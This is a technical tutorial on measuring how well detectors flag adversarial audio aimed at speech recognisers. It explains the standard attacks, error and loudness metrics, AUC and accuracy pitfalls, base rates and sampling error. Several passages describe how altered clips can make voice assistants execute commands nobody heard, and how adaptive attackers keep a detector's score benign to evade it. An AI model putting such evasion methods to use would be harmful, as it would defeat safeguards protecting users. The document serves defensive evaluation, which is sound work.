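# Evaluating adversarial audio defences against non-adaptive attacks: metrics and their limits

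## Adversarial audio, the standard attacks and how detectors work

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has altered slightly so that a speech system gets it wrong while a human listener notices little or nothing. The usual target is an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, which turns recorded speech into text. Voice assistants rely on ASR, so an altered clip could make an assistant carry out a command that nobody in the room heard. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, suggested that an attack broadcast over radio or television could reach many households at once. Adversarial audio can also protect people. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, designed their attack for dissidents who want to keep a state's phone surveillance from transcribing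 their calls.

Some defences try to flag altered clips before a system acts on their transcripts. Researchers usually test such a detector by generating clips with published attacks, mixing them with ordinary speech and reporting how well the detector tells the two apart. The attacks' designers did not have the detector in mind, so the results measure its performance against an attacker who is not trying to evade it.

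### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a list of numbers. At 16 kHz, the sampling rate in most of this research, one second of speech gives 16,000 samples, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. A recogniser cuts this list into short frames and computes how much energy each frame holds at each frequency. Most recognisers then regroup the frequencies on the mel scale, which spaces them roughly by how far apart they sound to people. A neural network processes the resulting frames in order.

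For each frame the network gives a probability distribution over tokens, which may be characters or fragments of words. In DeepSpeech, the open-source recogniser that Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked, there are 50 frames per second, and the tokens are the letters a to z, the space and a blank symbol. To get text, a decoder chooses one token per frame, merges repeats and then drops the blanks, so that "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many token sequences collapse to the same phrase, and the probability of a phrase $p$ is the sum over all of them:

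$$\Pr(p \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \text{ collapsing to } p} \; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that the network gives to token $\pi_i$ at frame $i$. The negative logarithm of this sum is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss. Developers minimise it in training to make the correct transcription likely, and an attacker can minimise it to make a wrong one likely.

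Other recognisers differ in the later stages. Kaldi, the toolkit that Schönherr and colleagues attacked, uses its network to score phonetic units and then searches a graph for the most probable word sequence. Google's Lingvo uses one network to encode the sound and another to write out the text. In all three, the path from raw samples to probabilities is differentiable, so an attacker who holds the model's parameters can compute how a small change to any sample would shift the output.

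### How large is a perturbation?

An adversarial example is a clip $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original recording and $\delta$, the perturbation, is a list of numbers added to it sample by sample. The simplest measure of distortion is the largest change to any one sample, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier attacks kept this between 100 and 400, which is 0.3% to 1.2% of the maximum on the 16-bit scale.

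A change of 100 is easier to hear in a whisper than in a shout, so Carlini and Wagner also compared the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech, in decibels:

$$dB_x(\delta) = dB(\delta) - dB(x), \qquad dB(x) = \max_i \, 20 \log_{10} |x_i|$$

The perturbation is quieter than the original audio, so the result is negative, and a more negative number means a quieter perturbation. Doubling the perturbation's peak adds about 6 dB. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average on its test clips rose with the cap on the peak, from −41.86 dB at a cap of 100 to −35.84 dB at 200 and −29.82 dB at 400. A figure of −31 dB is roughly the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

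The sign is easy to misread because papers subtract in different orders. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) reverses Carlini and Wagner's order and reports $dB(x) - dB(\delta)$, which gives positive numbers, with higher values meaning a quieter perturbation. Carlini and Wagner's −31 dB is therefore 31 dB in *DistriBlock*.

Both measures use only peaks, so a single loud sample sets the value for the whole clip. Pizarro and colleagues therefore add a segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of the speech with that of the perturbation frame by frame and averages the results. Peak and segmental measures can rank attacks differently. On one of the study's English recognisers, clips from a genetic attack measured 33.59 dB by peak, against 25.91 dB for clips from projected gradient descent (both described below), so the genetic clips appeared quieter. By the segmental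 measure they were noisier, at 6.49 against 15.13.

Neither number shows whether a person would notice. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues asked listeners whether individual clips contained any background noise. The listeners reported noise in 66% of the clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method and in 19% of untouched recordings.

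### How wrong is a transcription?

The character error rate (CER) starts from the edit distance between two strings, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Dividing by a length gives the rate. The word error rate (WER) does the same with whole words:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

with $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions, $I$ insertions and $N$ words in the reference text.

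The Kenansville paper takes its title from a real case, in which Abdullah and colleagues altered a recording of "no evil" and a recogniser returned "kenansville". Turning the first string into the second takes at least 7 edits: inserting "k" and "e" at the front (2), replacing "o", the space and "e" with "a", "n" and "s" (3), and adding "l" and "e" at the end (2). Neekhara and colleagues divide by the length of the original transcription, which is 7 characters counting the space, so their formula gives a CER of 7/7, or 100%. Hussain and colleagues divide by the length of the longer string, here 11 characters, which would give 7/11, or 64%.

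An error rate can exceed 100% if it is divided by the length of the original (reference) string, but not if it is divided by the length of the longer string. In one of Neekhara and colleagues' settings, the average CER was 1.11 because the recogniser's output was often longer than what the speaker had said. Pizarro and colleagues also divide both CER and WER by the reference length, and some of their WERs exceed 100%. A fixed threshold such as "CER above 0.5" is harder to exceed under the formula in *WaveGuard*, which divides by the longer length, so error rates from two papers can be compared only after checking the denominators.

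The reference text also depends on the attack. In a targeted attack, which tries to force a chosen phrase, the reference is the attacker's phrase, and a WER of zero means complete success. In an untargeted attack, which only tries to spoil the transcription, the reference is the correct text and the attacker wants a high WER. Many papers on targeted attacks use exact match as the measure of success instead of error rates. Exact match is a demanding test even for clean speech. On 1,000 clean clips, Qin and colleagues measured a WER of 4.47%, but the recogniser got only 58.6% of the sentences entirely right.

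### The standard attacks

Evaluations of detectors often use the same few attacks, all from 2019 or earlier. These attacks are outdated, and the recognisers they first broke have long had successors, but researchers still use clips from the attacks as test sets. Hussain and colleagues tested their detector on clips from four of them, and Pizarro and colleagues used clips from five.

Most of these attacks require white-box access, meaning the attacker has the recogniser's full architecture and parameters. *SoK* (2021), a survey of speech recognition security, attributes this to their use of gradients, which an attacker cannot compute without knowing every layer of the network. A black-box attacker can only submit clips and observe the recogniser's output.

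Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack searches for the quietest perturbation that makes the recogniser output a phrase of the attacker's choice. It lowers the CTC loss for that phrase and the size of the perturbation together. The attack needs white-box access and succeeds only if the transcript matches the phrase exactly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten target phrases on each of 100 recordings and succeeded every time, with an average perturbation of −31 dB. However, they fed the clips to the recogniser as files, with no loudspeaker or microphone in between.

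In the psychoacoustic attack, a perturbation counts as small if listeners can barely hear it. A loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies, which is why MP3 compression can discard part of a recording without audible loss, and the attack puts its perturbation in those masked regions. It is also a targeted, white-box method. Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 hearing thresholds to attack Kaldi and produced their target transcription in up to 98% of cases. Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, first finding a perturbation that worked and then reshaping it to fall below the masking threshold. All 1,000 of their clips produced the exact target sentence, and listeners reported noise in 23% of them, not significantly more than the 19% for clean audio. In a side-by-side comparison, listeners still chose the clean recording as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected from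 guessing.

The reshaping stage of the psychoacoustic attack doesn't limit how much each sample can change, so peak measures make the perturbation seem more audible than it is. On one English recogniser, Pizarro and colleagues recorded 53.54 dB for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 37.68 dB for the psychoacoustic one. Higher values mean quieter perturbations, so the attack designed to be harder to hear measured almost 16 dB louder.

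When Qin and colleagues passed clips from both attacks through simulated rooms, the success rate fell to zero. Their robust version optimises the perturbation over many randomly drawn rooms, so that the recogniser outputs the target phrase on average across them. The attacker needs white-box access to the recogniser and a description of the range of likely rooms, but not of the actual room. An attack again succeeds only if the recogniser outputs the exact target sentence, now after simulated reverberation. About 63% of the robust clips succeeded, twice the 31% of clean sentences that the recogniser got fully right in the same rooms. Adding the masking step lowered the success rate to about 50%, and listeners heard noise in 83% of those clips. Qin and colleagues never got the clips to work through a real loudspeaker. When Hussain and colleagues recreated the robust attack for their test set,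 it produced the intended phrase in 47% of 100 clips.

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for every recording. Neekhara and colleagues instead computed a single universal perturbation that makes a recogniser mistranscribe almost any speech it is added to. They optimised it to produce a large CTC loss on the correct text across a training collection, while capping the change to each audio sample. The attacker needs white-box access to compute the perturbation but no access to the model afterwards. The attack is untargeted and counts as successful when the CER exceeds 0.5. In the test on DeepSpeech, it succeeded on 89% of unseen clips with a cap of 300. It also worked, though less often, on a second recogniser of a different design that was not used to compute the perturbation, with success rates of 42% at the same cap and 63% at a cap of 400.

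The genetic attack needs only the model's output scores, not its gradients. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) added random noise to copies of a clip, kept the copies the recogniser scored highest for the target label, and recombined and mutated them over many generations. They counted the attack as successful when a recogniser of short spoken commands chose the target label. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, reports that the attack succeeded 87% of the time and that 89% of listeners still recognised the original audio.

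Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) later used this method in *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* to generate 1,800 clips for a ten-word recogniser. They discarded the 128 that it still classified correctly and tested their detector on the rest. Pizarro and colleagues also later ran an untargeted version against recognisers of full sentences. It did limited damage, with WERs between 18% and 44%, so many of the "adversarial" transcriptions differ from the truth by only a few words.

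Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a general-purpose method that works on any differentiable model. It repeatedly changes the input in the direction that most increases the error, and reduces the perturbation whenever it exceeds a set size. It needs white-box access, and its untargeted form succeeds when the WER is high. Pizarro and colleagues capped the perturbation at about one eighteenth of the magnitude of the speech, and the attack produced WERs of 90% to 126%, with at least one mistake in every sentence.

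The Kenansville attack, from Abdullah and colleagues, splits a recording into components, for example by frequency, and discards the faintest ones, on the theory that recognisers rely on parts of the audio that people do not need to understand speech. It searches for the smallest removal that still produces an error, and any wrong transcription counts as a success. It treats the recogniser as a black box and needs fewer than 15 queries, whereas Abdullah and colleagues report that earlier genetic attacks needed hundreds of thousands.

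Abdullah and colleagues report that their listeners perceived no significant difference between altered and normal audio. That finding does not apply to every test set labelled with the attack's name. Pizarro and colleagues chose a harsh setting because milder ones barely affected their recognisers, and the resulting change had a peak nearly half as high as the speech's. They describe all their untargeted clips as easily noticeable to a person.

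### Detectors, and what the attacker knows about them

A detector computes a single number, the score, from a clip and flags the clip as adversarial when the score crosses a threshold. Hussain and colleagues distort the clip mildly and use the character error rate (CER) between the transcriptions before and after as the score, because a perturbation tuned to one exact waveform tends to stop working when the waveform changes. Pizarro and colleagues instead base the score on how uncertain the network's token probabilities are.

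The threshold is a separate decision, and a stricter one catches more adversarial clips but also flags more benign ones. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial clips that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign clips that it flags. AUC summarises the score's performance across all thresholds, while detection accuracy is the share of clips labelled correctly at one threshold.

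Detecting an adversarial clip is much easier than recovering what the speaker said, as sample transcriptions from Hussain and colleagues show. In one recording the speaker says "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and Carlini and Wagner's attack makes the recogniser transcribe it as "browse to evil dot com". After the defence filters the audio, the recogniser returns "srown to withe cot gom". This differs enough from the attacker's phrase for a detector to flag the clip, but it is useless as a record of the speech. When the defence instead rounds the samples to a coarser scale, the recogniser returns nearly the whole original sentence. A high detection score therefore means that the system can refuse the clip, but does not guarantee that the user's real request will get through.

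An attacker designs a non-adaptive attack, which some papers call oblivious or zero-knowledge, without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows some or all of the defence and tries to defeat it. Whether an attack is adaptive is separate from how much access the attacker has to the recogniser, though the two are easy to confuse. In a standard evaluation with Carlini and Wagner's clips, the attacker knows every parameter of the recogniser but nothing about the detector, so the attack is both white-box and non-adaptive.

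An adaptive attacker must make a clip that still produces the target phrase and also keeps its score on the benign side of the threshold. Against a detector that compares transcriptions from before and after a distortion, for instance, the perturbation must yield the target phrase in both. Meeting the extra requirement usually has a drawback for the attacker, most often a louder perturbation. An adaptive evaluation measures the size of that drawback, while a test on fixed clips gives no information about it. Hussain and colleagues regard protection against zero-knowledge attackers as the bare minimum.

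Non-adaptive attacks are not always easy to detect. Abdullah and colleagues ran their Kenansville clips against a detector that compares the transcription of the first half of a recording with that of the whole. The detector did no better than guessing, even though they assumed the attacker did not know it existed. It had done very well against earlier attacks, so even a score on fixed clips depends heavily on which attacks the evaluator picked.

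## How AUC and detection accuracy are computed, and what they leave out

Testing a detector produces two lists of scores, one for benign clips and one for adversarial clips. AUC, detection accuracy and the other common metrics are different ways of measuring how well the scores separate the two groups, and ten clips are enough to show how each one works. Suppose a detector filters every clip and scores it by the CER between the transcriptions before and after. It gives these results:

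- Benign clips: 0.00, 0.04, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45
- Adversarial clips: 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95

These numbers are made up, but their pattern is realistic. Filtering barely changes the transcriptions of most benign clips but garbles those of most adversarial ones. The exceptions are a benign clip at 0.45, which might be a noisy recording, and an adversarial clip at 0.15, whose perturbation mostly survives the filter.

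### Accuracy at one threshold

Once the evaluator sets a threshold, each adversarial clip counts as a true positive (TP) or a false negative (FN), and each benign clip as a false positive (FP), or false alarm, or a true negative (TN). In terms of these counts,

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FN + FP + TN}$$

At a threshold of 0.47, the detector flags four of the five adversarial clips and none of the benign ones. It labels nine of the ten clips correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. Lower thresholds give different results:

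| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 80% | 0% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.17 | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.12 | 100% | 40% | 80% |
| 0.09 | 100% | 60% | 70% |

To catch the last adversarial clip, the detector has to accept two false alarms.

When a test set holds equal numbers of benign and adversarial clips, accuracy depends only on the difference between the two rates:

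$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

A detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% therefore has the same accuracy as one with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of zero. A user would notice the difference, because the first rejects a tenth of ordinary speech and the second rejects none.

The accuracy figure also depends on how the evaluator picked the threshold. In the example, any threshold between 0.45 and 0.50 gives 90%, but nobody could know that before seeing the scores. An evaluator who tunes the threshold on the test clips gets an accuracy that is too high, because the threshold fits chance features of that sample. Hussain and colleagues avoid this by choosing the best threshold on a separate set of 50 adversarial and benign clips, but their threshold still depends on the scores of known attacks. A threshold chosen only to cap the FPR can be set using benign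 speech alone.

### The ROC curve and the area under it

AUC is computed over all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. When the threshold is above every score, the detector flags nothing, and as the threshold falls, the detector flags more clips until it flags them all. Plotting the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, while the curve for a detector that scores clips at random stays near the diagonal.

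In the example, the four highest scores belong to adversarial clips, so the curve climbs to a TPR of 0.8 while the FPR is still zero. It moves right to an FPR of 0.4 as the threshold passes the benign clips at 0.45 and 0.20. It then climbs to 1 at the adversarial clip at 0.15 and continues right to the corner. The area under it is

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 1.0 = 0.92$$

The AUC is also the fraction of adversarial-benign pairs in which the adversarial clip has the higher score, and counting these pairs is a simpler way to compute it. There are 25 pairs here. The four high-scoring adversarial clips each score higher than all five benign clips, which accounts for 20 pairs. The adversarial clip at 0.15 scores higher than three benign clips, which brings the total to 23, so the AUC is 23/25, or 0.92.

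The two methods have to agree. Each benign clip moves the curve to the right by one fifth. The strip of area under that move is as tall as the TPR at that point, and the TPR there is the share of adversarial clips that score higher than this benign clip. Adding up the strips therefore gives the share of all pairs in which the adversarial clip wins. In general, with $S_{adv}$ the score of a random adversarial clip and $S_{ben}$ the score of a random benign one,

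$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(S_{adv} > S_{ben}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S_{adv} = S_{ben})$$

The standard reference for this reading of AUC is a radiology paper, Hanley and McNeil's *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (1982). It used one reader's ratings of 109 CT images, on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Hanley and McNeil compared each of the 51 images from patients with disease with each of the 58 from patients without it. The image from the patient with disease was rated more abnormal in 89.3% of the comparisons, with ties counting half. The area under the ROC curve, with its points joined by straight lines, was also 0.893. They also point out that the proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. AUC therefore applies as well to CER, which clusters at zero, as to a score with a bell-shaped distribution.

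Ties are rare for many kinds of score but common for CER. A benign clip scores exactly 0 if filtering leaves its transcription unchanged, and so does an adversarial clip if the attacker makes the target phrase withstand filtering. If every clip in a test scored 0, the detector would be useless. Its AUC would be 0.5 with ties counted as half, but a perfect 1 with ties counted as wins for the adversarial clip.

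AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it cannot show whether a particular threshold will work in practice. Suppose the detector moves to a noisier room and every score in the example rises by 0.5. The order stays the same and the AUC is still 0.92, but the old threshold of 0.47 now flags all ten clips, and accuracy drops to 50%. The pairwise comparison also gives the detector an advantage it lacks in use, where it must accept or reject each clip without a second one for comparison. Hanley and McNeil describe the area as a measure of potential discrimination, which leaves out the real mix of cases and how much harm each kind of error does.

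### What happens when an attacker targets the score

Now suppose an adaptive attacker makes the target phrase survive the filter. The benign scores don't change, but the adversarial scores fall to 0.00, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08.

In the pairwise count, the adversarial clip at 0.00 ties with one benign clip, which counts as half a point. The clips at 0.02 and 0.03 each score higher than one benign clip, and those at 0.05 and 0.08 each score higher than two. The total is 6.5 out of 25, an AUC of 0.26. At the old threshold of 0.47, the detector flags nothing, so it classifies the five benign clips correctly and the five adversarial clips incorrectly, for an accuracy of 50%.

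| Metric | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy at threshold 0.47 | 90% | 50% |
| TPR at zero FPR | 80% | 0% |

If the detector raises no false alarms, an attack can't push accuracy below 50%, because half of the test set consists of benign clips that the attacker can't change. The detector classifies these correctly even when the attack reduces the TPR to zero. AUC can fall all the way to 0, which happens when every adversarial clip scores below every benign one. An AUC below 0.5 means that adversarial clips usually score as more normal than real speech. This is a plausible result of an attack that optimises for stable transcriptions, because real speech is not optimised for stability. Hussain and colleagues report this pattern for three versions of their detector, on which an adaptive attack brought the AUC down to 0.31, 0.11 and 0.45 while accuracy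 was exactly 50.0% each time.

A detector with false alarms can have an accuracy below 50%. With a threshold of 0.09 in the example, the detector flags three benign clips and no adversarial ones after the adaptive attack, so its accuracy is 20%. The lowest accuracy an attacker can force on a balanced set is (1 − FPR)/2, or 49.5% when the FPR is 1%. Pizarro and colleagues report one accuracy of 35.5% under an adaptive attack, on 100 clips of each kind. The formula for balanced sets gives an FPR 29 percentage points above the TPR, so the detector must have flagged at least 29 of the benign clips, although its threshold was meant to keep the FPR at or below 1% where feasible.

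The defender could reverse the rule and flag low scores, which would raise the AUC from 0.26 to 0.74 on the same clips. But the reversed detector would reject the speech that the recogniser transcribes most reliably, and its AUC against the original attack would be 0.08. An attacker who learned of the change could also aim for scores in the middle of the benign range instead of at the bottom.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

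A balanced test set has one adversarial clip for every benign one, but almost every clip a voice assistant receives in ordinary use is benign, so a larger share of a detector's alarms are false. Suppose one clip in 10,000 is adversarial and a detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%. Out of a million clips, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are benign, and it flags 9,999 of those. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, slightly less than 1%, are correct.

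The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of adversarial clips in the whole stream, also known as the base rate, then Bayes' theorem gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

People tend to ignore $\pi$ when they estimate this figure, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, introduced it to computer security using a medical test with the same numbers as the example above, then applied it to software that monitors networks for intrusions. He imagined a small network with 100,000 logged events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it needs an FPR of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At an FPR of one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms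 are real.

The TPR matters much less. When Axelsson reduced it from 100% to 70% and kept the FPR at one in 100,000, the share of alarms that were real fell only from 66% to 58%. Drawing on studies of people who monitor power stations and factories, he also concluded that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm that was false half the time.

The comparison with speech is imperfect, because nobody reviews a voice assistant's alarms. When the assistant raises a false alarm, it refuses the clip and the user has to repeat the request. For someone who gives 20 commands a day, an FPR of 1% means one legitimate command refused about every five days. Hussain and colleagues conclude that the FPR has to be extremely low in systems that serve the public, because legitimate commands far outnumber adversarial ones.

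The base rate is also a guess, because nobody has a reliable count of adversarial clips in real traffic. It can rise suddenly, since attackers decide when to attack. The same detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, would be 99% on a balanced test set but 50% if one clip in 100 were adversarial. Reported precision therefore depends on the mix of clips in the test set as much as on the quality of the detector, and readers have to recompute it for the mix they expect in use.

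Accuracy can also be misleading, even when measured on a realistic mix of adversarial and benign clips. If one clip in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate, while one with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% is 99% accurate.

### TPR at a fixed FPR, and the equal error rate

Because even a small FPR produces so many false alarms, the left edge of the ROC curve matters far more than the rest. AUC gives every part of the curve the same weight. Consider two detectors, each tested on 100 benign and 100 adversarial clips:

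- Detector A gives 8 benign clips higher scores than any adversarial clip. The other 92 benign clips score below all the adversarial ones.
- Detector B gives 8 adversarial clips lower scores than any benign clip. The other 92 adversarial clips score above all the benign ones.

Each detector ranks 800 of the 10,000 pairs incorrectly, so both have an AUC of 0.92. Both also reach 96% accuracy at their best thresholds. But when the FPR is limited to 1%, detector A catches no adversarial clips, because at least seven benign clips score below the threshold but above every adversarial clip. Detector B catches 92% of the adversarial clips with no false alarms. Only detector B would be of much use in a voice assistant, but the two detectors have the same AUC and best accuracy.

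The usual remedy is to report the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 1% or 0.1%. The evaluator sets the threshold so that at most that share of benign clips triggers an alarm, and measures the share of adversarial clips the detector catches. The result doesn't depend on the base rate, and it describes a setting that someone might use in practice. However, the threshold depends on a handful of benign clips. With 100 benign clips, an FPR of 1% means one false alarm, so the second-highest benign score sets the threshold.

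Another single-number summary is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses adversarial clips as often as it flags benign ones:

$$\text{EER} = \text{FPR} = 1 - \text{TPR}$$

In the ten-clip example, this happens at a threshold of 0.40. The detector misses one of the five adversarial clips and flags one of the five benign clips, so the EER is 20%. After the adaptive attack, the two error rates are equal at a threshold of about 0.045, and the EER is 60%. Unlike AUC and accuracy, the EER is better when it is lower. An EER above 50%, like an AUC below 0.5, indicates that the detector does worse than chance.

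The EER is convenient because it requires no choice of FPR, but it therefore describes the detector at a threshold that few operators would pick, since missed attacks and false alarms are rarely equally harmful or equally common. Detectors A and B both have an EER of about 8%, even though they behave very differently at low FPRs.

### Sampling error

AUC and detection accuracy would differ somewhat on another sample of test clips, and audio test sets are often small. Hussain and colleagues made 100 test clips per attack, as did Pizarro and colleagues, partly because targeted attacks are slow to compute. Pizarro and colleagues note that a longer clip can take up to an hour.

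Zero false alarms in 100 benign clips sounds like a perfect record. If the true FPR is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ independent clips is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest FPR that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 100 benign clips is flagged, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true FPR is about 3%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The worked example has only five benign clips, too few for this approximation. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 45%, even though the observed FPR is zero.

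One false alarm in 100 clips, an observed FPR of 1%, is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 4.7%. Lower FPRs take more clips to verify. If one clip in 10,000 is adversarial, the FPR must also be about one in 10,000 for half of the alarms to be real. To support that claim, an evaluator would need to test about 30,000 benign clips without a false alarm. Benign clips are far easier to obtain than adversarial ones, because any recorded speech will do and the clips don't have to be optimised.

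For AUC, Hanley and McNeil give a formula for the standard error, which measures how much the figure would typically vary from one sample to the next. With $n_A$ adversarial clips, $n_B$ benign clips and an AUC of $\theta$,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_A - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_B - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_A \, n_B}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random adversarial clips both outscore the same random benign clip, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random adversarial clip outscores two random benign clips. They account for the dependence between pairs that share a clip, which makes 10,000 pairs much less informative than 10,000 independent comparisons. Hanley and McNeil found that the approximations $Q_1 = \theta/(2-\theta)$ and $Q_2 = 2\theta^2/(1+\theta)$ work well for a range of score distributions.

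For an AUC of 0.92 on 100 adversarial and 100 benign clips, $Q_1$ is about 0.852, $Q_2$ is about 0.882, and the standard error is 0.020. An approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC, runs from 0.88 to 0.96. With only five clips of each kind, as in the worked example, the standard error is about 0.10. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many clips.

The formula becomes unreliable near an AUC of 1, where many reported results for audio detectors fall. For an AUC of 0.99 on two sets of 100 clips, it gives an interval that ends at 1.004, above the maximum possible AUC. For an AUC of exactly 1.00, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. A detector that scores perfectly on 100 clips may still make errors on others, just as one with no false alarms in a test may still produce them later. Hanley and McNeil recommend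 an exact, asymmetric interval near 1 because the estimates become skewed there.

In audio, evaluators usually make each adversarial clip from a benign clip in the test set, which violates the formula's assumption that the two groups are independent samples. Pizarro and colleagues also used the same benign clips for every attack. If those clips happen to be unusually clean, the detector will look better against all the attacks, so good results against five attacks are not five independent confirmations.

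#### Comparing two detectors

Small differences in AUC between detectors are hard to establish with separate test sets. According to Hanley and McNeil's table of sample sizes, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of confirming a true difference between AUCs of 0.90 and 0.95 needs 228 positive and 228 negative cases for each detector. A difference between 0.90 and 0.925 requires 960 of each. These figures assume a one-sided test at the 5% level.

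Running both detectors on the same clips reduces the number needed, provided that the analysis takes the shared clips into account. A difficult clip tends to be difficult for both detectors, so much of the sampling error cancels when one AUC is subtracted from the other. With $r$ the correlation between the two AUCs,

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 - 2\,r\,SE_1\,SE_2}$$

Suppose two detectors have AUCs of 0.92 and 0.95 on the same 200 clips, 100 of each class, with standard errors of 0.020 and 0.016. If the evaluator ignores the pairing and sets $r$, the correlation between the two AUCs, to zero, the difference of 0.03 is only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance. If $r$ is 0.7, the same difference is 2.1 standard errors, enough to pass the usual 5% test. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves*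 (1983), gives a way to estimate $r$ that assumes the scores come from underlying normal distributions. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) gives a nonparametric alternative that doesn't need this assumption.

The same idea applies to accuracy, where only the clips on which the detectors disagree help show which is better. For example, one detector might get 186 of 200 clips right and another 180. If they disagree on just six clips and the better detector is right on all six, an exact two-sided test gives a 3% probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance. If they disagree on ten clips and split them eight to two, the accuracies are the same but the probability is 11%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only the two accuracies.

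### One attack or the worst attack

Testing on more clips from the same attack reduces the sampling error, but gives no information about how the defence performs against other attacks, however large the test set.

Let $s(x)$ be the detector's score for a clip $x$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the distortion budget, the largest perturbation that the attacker is willing to use. An attack $a$ is any method that changes a recording $x$ into a clip $a(x)$ that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and achieves the attacker's goal, such as a chosen transcription. Call the set of all such attacks $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$. For a single attack, the AUC over random recordings $X$ and $X'$ is

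$$\text{AUC}(a) = \Pr\big(s(a(X)) > s(X')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(a(X)) = s(X')\big)$$

A test on clips from one published attack, $a_0$, estimates $\text{AUC}(a_0)$. Real attackers can use any method in the set, so the security of the detector depends on the lowest value that any of them can reach:

$$\text{AUC}^*(\varepsilon) = \inf_{a \in \mathcal{A}_\varepsilon} \text{AUC}(a) \;\le\; \text{AUC}(a_0)$$

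The inequality holds because $a_0$ is one of the attacks in the set. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the detector's security, and it doesn't limit how much lower the true value might be. In the ten-clip example, $\text{AUC}^*$ is at most 0.92 based on the fixed attack, and at most 0.26 if the adaptive attack fits within the same budget. The same argument applies to the TPR at a fixed FPR and to accuracy at a fixed threshold.

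Even the upper bound holds only if the tested clips belong to $\mathcal{A}_\varepsilon$. If the perturbation is louder than $\varepsilon$, the result applies only to a larger budget. A clip that doesn't produce the attacker's phrase is a failed attack, so a detector that flags it hasn't prevented a successful one. An evaluator who counts failed clips as adversarial can therefore get a high AUC from an attack that rarely works.

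Testing several attacks tightens the bound if the evaluator uses the worst result. An average over attacks is never lower than the worst of them, so it can make the detector look safer than the tests show. An attacker can also do better than any single method by choosing the best one for each recording. Suppose a second attack on the same five recordings gives scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.15, which are the original adversarial scores in reverse order. Each attack alone gives an AUC of 0.92. An attacker who runs both and keeps the lower-scoring clip for each recording gets 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.15, and the AUC falls to 0.84. An evaluator who already has clips from both attacks can calculate this without making new ones.

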